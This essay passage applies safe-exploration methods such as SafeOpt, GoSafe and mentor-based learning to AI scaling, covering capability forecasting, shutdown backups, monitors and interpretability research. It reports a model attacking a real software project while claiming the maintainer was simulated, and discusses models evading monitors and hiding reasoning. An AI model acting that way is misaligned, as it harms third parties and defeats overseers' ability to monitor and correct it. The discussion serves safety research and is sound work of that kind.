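Suppose a simulator gives m(x) = 1 − 0.2x for the earlier line f(x) = 1 − 0.25x, with a safety threshold of 0. Suppose also that ρ is known to be 1 and that the error is known to change by at most 0.1 per unit. A real test at 0 finds no error there, so f(x) must be at least 1 − 0.2x − 0.1x, which certifies everything up to 3.33 as safe. With only a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, the same test would certify points only up to 2.

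With a simulator, the explorer no longer has to assume that safety is smooth, only that the simulator's error is. A cliff in f is harmless if the simulator has the same cliff, because the explorer finds it there and the error stays smooth. If the simulator lacks the cliff, the explorer may go over it.

Lau and colleagues' SafeSlope algorithm also works without a known Lipschitz constant L. It uses a Gaussian process to calculate a confidence interval for the slope between neighbouring options, and takes the steepest slope in that interval as a local limit. The theorem guarantees that all trials are safe with high probability, but only if f is a random draw from the Gaussian process the user specified. With the usual kernels, such draws have no sudden drops. SafeSlope also begins its real trials at the option that looks best in the approximate model, so a serious error in that model could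 make the first trial unsafe.

A single constant ρ may also be too simple to describe the relation between low-fidelity and high-fidelity trials. Lu, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Fused Gaussian Process Bandit Framework for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* that existing methods often oversimplify this relation. Their method allows for uncertainty in the estimated relation, but their guarantee covers how close the explorer gets to the best option, not safety.

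### Forecasting a large model from small ones

AI developers use small models as inexpensive trials for large ones. But an engineer can use a simulator to test the same setting they want to try on the machine, whereas a small model is a different system from the large one. If the small model lacks an ability entirely, the developer has nothing to extrapolate from.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found a partial solution in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. When they fine-tuned small models on a task, the ability to do it appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would. A fine-tuned small model therefore gives a preview of a larger model's ability on that one task.

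Their method has two parts. They first describe performance on the task as

performance = A·max(E − loss, 0) + B,

which stays flat at B until the model's pretraining loss falls to E, then rises in a straight line. E is the point of emergence. Fine-tuning on more examples moves E to higher losses, and they fit this shift with the curve

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C,

where D is the number of examples. Extending the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning. The method therefore assumes that the point of emergence moves smoothly with the amount of fine-tuning data, and it allows performance to turn upwards abruptly as models grow.

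Snell and colleagues fitted the curves to partly trained versions of a model with 3 billion parameters, then checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks they tried, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the strongest of the small models to see how far ahead the method could still predict.

| Task | Furthest successful prediction, in training computation |
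|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 4.3 times ahead |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9 times ahead |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times ahead |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times ahead |

A forecast that reaches 4.3 times ahead would just cover the fourfold interval between tests in Anthropic's 2023 policy. If the forecast reached only 1.9 times ahead, the developer would have to test before every doubling. None of the four forecasts reaches far enough to cover Osogami's tenfold step.

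The standard of success was also generous. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues predicted when models in Meta's Llama 2 series would begin to solve problems from APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which even the largest, with 70 billion parameters, scored almost zero. They predicted emergence at a loss 0.15 below that model's, which they estimated would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Since a loss difference of 0.15 corresponded to a model more than four times as large, an error of 0.1 could matter a great deal. A safe explorer would plan for emergence at the low end of the range, 250 billion. Nobody could check the forecast, because Meta did not train a larger Llama 2.

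These forecasts also require the developer to know which ability to look for and to have examples of it. Examples may be scarce for the most dangerous abilities, and no one has any for an ability nobody has thought of. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning may work less well for agents that combine many skills, and that the results may not carry over to models with other architectures or training methods. They don't know why fine-tuning shifts when an ability emerges. It may speed up a change inside the model or bring out an ability that was already there.

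Small trials can also understate the benefit of new training methods. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) points out that many algorithmic improvements bring little or no benefit at small scale and become more valuable as training computation grows. In his example, which uses invented figures, mixture of experts (a design in which each token passes through only part of the network) makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵.

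Suppose a company tests such a method in small runs, measures a 1.1-fold gain, and then uses it in a model trained with three times as much compute as the last one. The company expects effective compute to rise by a factor of 3.3, but it rises by a factor of 12. That increase is twice the sixfold buffer that Anthropic once aimed for, and nothing in the small runs indicated that it would happen.

Davidson is mainly interested in whether AI could rapidly improve itself without additional hardware. He thinks scale dependence makes this only slightly less likely, because companies probably compare old and new algorithms every few months, at similar scales. In another invented example, a company's new algorithms are 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and 2.5 times as efficient at the previous year's scale of 10²⁵. A trial at a third of the full scale therefore understates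 the gain by about a quarter, a much smaller error than in the mixture-of-experts example. But such a trial takes a lot of compute, and it may itself produce a dangerous model.

### Switching to a backup in time

SafeOpt chooses a setting and then waits for the result, as if nobody could interrupt the trial. A robot's operator usually can. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, use this to reach safe regions that unsafe settings separate from the seed set. Their algorithm works in three stages:

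1. It enlarges the set of certified settings as SafeOpt does, always starting the robot from the same state.
2. It also varies the starting state, and so learns from which states each certified setting can keep the robot safe.
3. It tries settings it can't certify. If the robot reaches the border of the states from which a known setting can rescue it, the algorithm switches to that setting.

With high probability, the robot then never violates a safety limit. GoSafe will also find the best setting overall, as long as the robot wouldn't touch the border of the largest learnable region while using that setting.

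Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to keep a pole balanced upright. GoSafe had to interrupt most of its trials in the third stage, but it eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pole did not fall in any run. For comparison, they ran a method that only discourages unsafe settings twice. It found a similar controller in 28 trials the first time and 18 the second, but failed 10 and 7 times along the way. As in the quadrotor experiments, the researchers used a fixed β, so the safety theorem did not strictly cover the GoSafe runs.

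GoSafe replaces the smoothness assumption only in its third stage. The first two stages still use known Lipschitz constants, and the algorithm needs a seed set. In the third stage, safety may change abruptly from one setting to the next, but the robot's state must change continuously during the trial, so the robot can't become unsafe without first passing through a state where the explorer can intervene.

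The theorem also assumes the explorer monitors the state continuously. Real sensors take readings at intervals, so the explorer has to switch before the state reaches the border. If the state can move 2 units per second and the explorer needs a tenth of a second to detect the change and respond, the explorer must switch at least 0.2 units early. A faster system needs a wider margin or a shorter response time.

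For an AI model, the simplest backup is to stop it. A developer could also take away its tools and network access, or hand its work to an older model with a better record. OpenAI's central stop system is one such backup. Backups can fail, as OpenAI's automatic shutdown did in September 2026. A backup that takes hours to react also needs a far wider margin than one that takes seconds.

GoSafe learns where its backups work before it relies on them. A developer could similarly rehearse shutdowns in increasingly difficult situations, for example with one agent running, then a thousand, then a thousand that have started other programs. The developer would then allow a new model only as much freedom as the rehearsals had covered.

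The comparison is weakest where harm is sudden or hard to see. A pendulum passes through every angle between upright and fallen, but a model can leak a password in a single message, and the monitor might detect nothing unusual before then. Stopping the model afterwards would not recover the password, so the developer would have to block the message before it was sent. A model that knows about the monitor may also be able to avoid triggering it, whereas a pendulum's controller can't anticipate the backup.

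A backup is therefore most useful against harm that develops through several visible steps, such as an intrusion into another organisation's network. It also works better before a model's release than after, because a developer can't stop copies it no longer controls.

### Asking a mentor

An explorer can avoid a dangerous trial altogether if someone else knows the result. That is the mentor's role in the work of Plaut and colleagues, whose agent asks for advice instead of trying every action itself. Their later paper gives a simple account of why this can succeed. An ordinary learning algorithm that predicts the mentor's choices limits how many mistakes the agent makes. Asking for help in unfamiliar situations limits how much harm each mistake can do. If the agent acts alone only when a relevant earlier answer lies within a distance ε, each mistake adds at most L·ε to the risk. With at most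 R mistakes, the total extra risk is at most

L·ε·R.

If a run lasts T steps and n numbers can describe each situation, setting ε to T^(−1/(n+1)) makes the bound on the extra risk shrink as T^(−1/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor.

| | One dimension | Ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Distance ε that counts as familiar | 0.001 | 0.28 |
| Mistakes R | about 32 | about 2 |
| Bound on extra risk | 0.03·L | 0.53·L |

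These figures are for a million steps and leave out the constants and the logarithm. The logarithm is about 14, which pushes the ten-dimensional bound far above 1 if L is 1, where it guarantees nothing. In ten dimensions, the agent would have to ask too often to cover every small region, so it has to treat quite different situations as familiar. The bound falls as T grows, but halving it in ten dimensions would take a run about four million times as long, even without the logarithm.

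The guarantee depends on what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, the assumption that advice for one situation also works in similar ones. This assumption can hold even when safety changes abruptly. A road becomes much more dangerous when it freezes, but if the mentor would slow down for a bend both before and after the freeze, the old advice still applies. The old advice misleads the agent only if the right action changes and the agent doesn't notice that the situation has changed.

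Plaut and colleagues consider a spot on an X-ray that measures 3 mm or 3.1 mm. If cancer risk rose sharply above 3 mm, a description based on size alone would wrongly make the two cases look similar. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description would place the cases far apart, and that the agent doesn't need to construct this description explicitly as long as it can recognise which situations are unfamiliar. But near an unknown jump, that may be just as hard as constructing the description. A scale for AI capability that stretched the distance around every jump would also make safety look smooth, but the developer would first have to know where the jumps were.

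It is also risky to let the agent judge which situations are familiar. When Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, it often justified this by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. A model that reasons this way may not ask for help when it most needs it. A separate program that detects unusual situations would at least not depend on the model's own account of its situation.

The mentor must also be competent. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better not to use AI at all. Such a mentor exists for many current tasks. For example, a surgeon can supervise a surgical robot, and a security engineer can review an agent's commands.

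The harder case is a model that can do things no expert understands. The mentor need not be as capable as the model in every respect, since refusing a plan may be easier than inventing one. Plaut and colleagues mention a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the agent eventually does as well as possible even though its mentor doesn't. The result requires the mentor to take only safe actions and to have some chance of taking the best one. But an expert who has never thought of the best action has no chance of taking it. An expert who refuses everything unfamiliar would be a safe mentor but would confine the model to what people already know how to do.

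Older AI models could help the expert evaluate a plan, and might eventually act as mentors themselves. They are available in large numbers and work fast enough to answer the questions a mentor would be asked. A person who spent a minute on each question would need more than 500 hours to answer all those the bound allows over a million steps in one dimension, and nearly 9,000 hours in ten. However, an older model with a good record may still be unreliable on plans beyond its own ability, and it may share flaws with a successor trained by similar methods.

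An AI agent can ask a person about an unfamiliar command, but the first company to train a model at a given level of capability has no one to ask what will happen. A company that is behind could ask the leader, if the leader were willing to share its test results and failures.

### Calculating safety from the model's structure

Bridge designers can calculate the stress in each part of a bridge from the part's shape and material, even for loads that nobody has applied, so they don't rely only on loading similar bridges until some fail. A comparable theory of neural networks would let a developer calculate how a new model behaves in situations no tester has tried, without assuming that it resembles the old one.

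The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is pursuing a version of this. Winer (2026) describes the plan as he sees it in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Researchers would detect structure as the model acquires it during training, and use that structure to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour directly from the model's weights. They would then train the model until the estimate was low enough.

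ARC hopes to estimate the probability of failures too rare to show up in tests, without having seen any examples of them. It calls an estimator mechanistic if it never relies on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, either in the whole model or in its parts. For example, a mechanistic estimator can't treat two neurons as usually active together just because they were on 100 inputs.

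Such a calculation would have to break the model into simpler pieces. Winer warns against examining one neuron at a time and concluding that the model can't deceive because no single neuron can. Deception would come from how the neurons interact. He therefore wants pieces that are simple and independent, so that they can't combine to produce harm the analysis has missed.

One of ARC's main results so far is an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network. It estimates a network's average output more efficiently than sampling does. But its accuracy is averaged over networks with random weights, and the inputs come from a simple random distribution. A frontier model has a more complicated architecture, weights shaped by long training, and inputs from real users. ARC would need estimators for such models, tools for finding the structure that training adds, a way to describe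 real inputs, and a mathematical definition of good behaviour.

Even then, an estimate doesn't necessarily provide a bound, because an estimator that is accurate on average may be badly wrong about one model. Training a model to lower the estimate could also favour models whose danger the estimator misses, so ARC wants an estimator that stays accurate under such training. The calculation also needs the model's weights, which don't exist before training. A developer could use it to decide whether to continue a run or release the result, but not to establish in advance that starting the run was safe.

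The largest interpretability teams have moved away from seeking complete explanations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. This has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has turned towards work that could improve safety now or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar, earlier change at Google DeepMind, whose team dropped ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of problems where it can measure its progress.

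Lindsey also says the work is urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic's team therefore works on detecting misaligned thoughts that a model doesn't put into words, and on tracing the causes of bad behaviour after an incident. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already support some of Anthropic's monitors, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

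These tools don't yet have a proven limit on their error, so a developer can't use them to calculate a safe step. They may be more useful for interrupting a trial. A monitor that detects a harmful plan before the model acts on it would give the developer more time to switch to a backup, even if nobody could fully explain how the model formed the plan.
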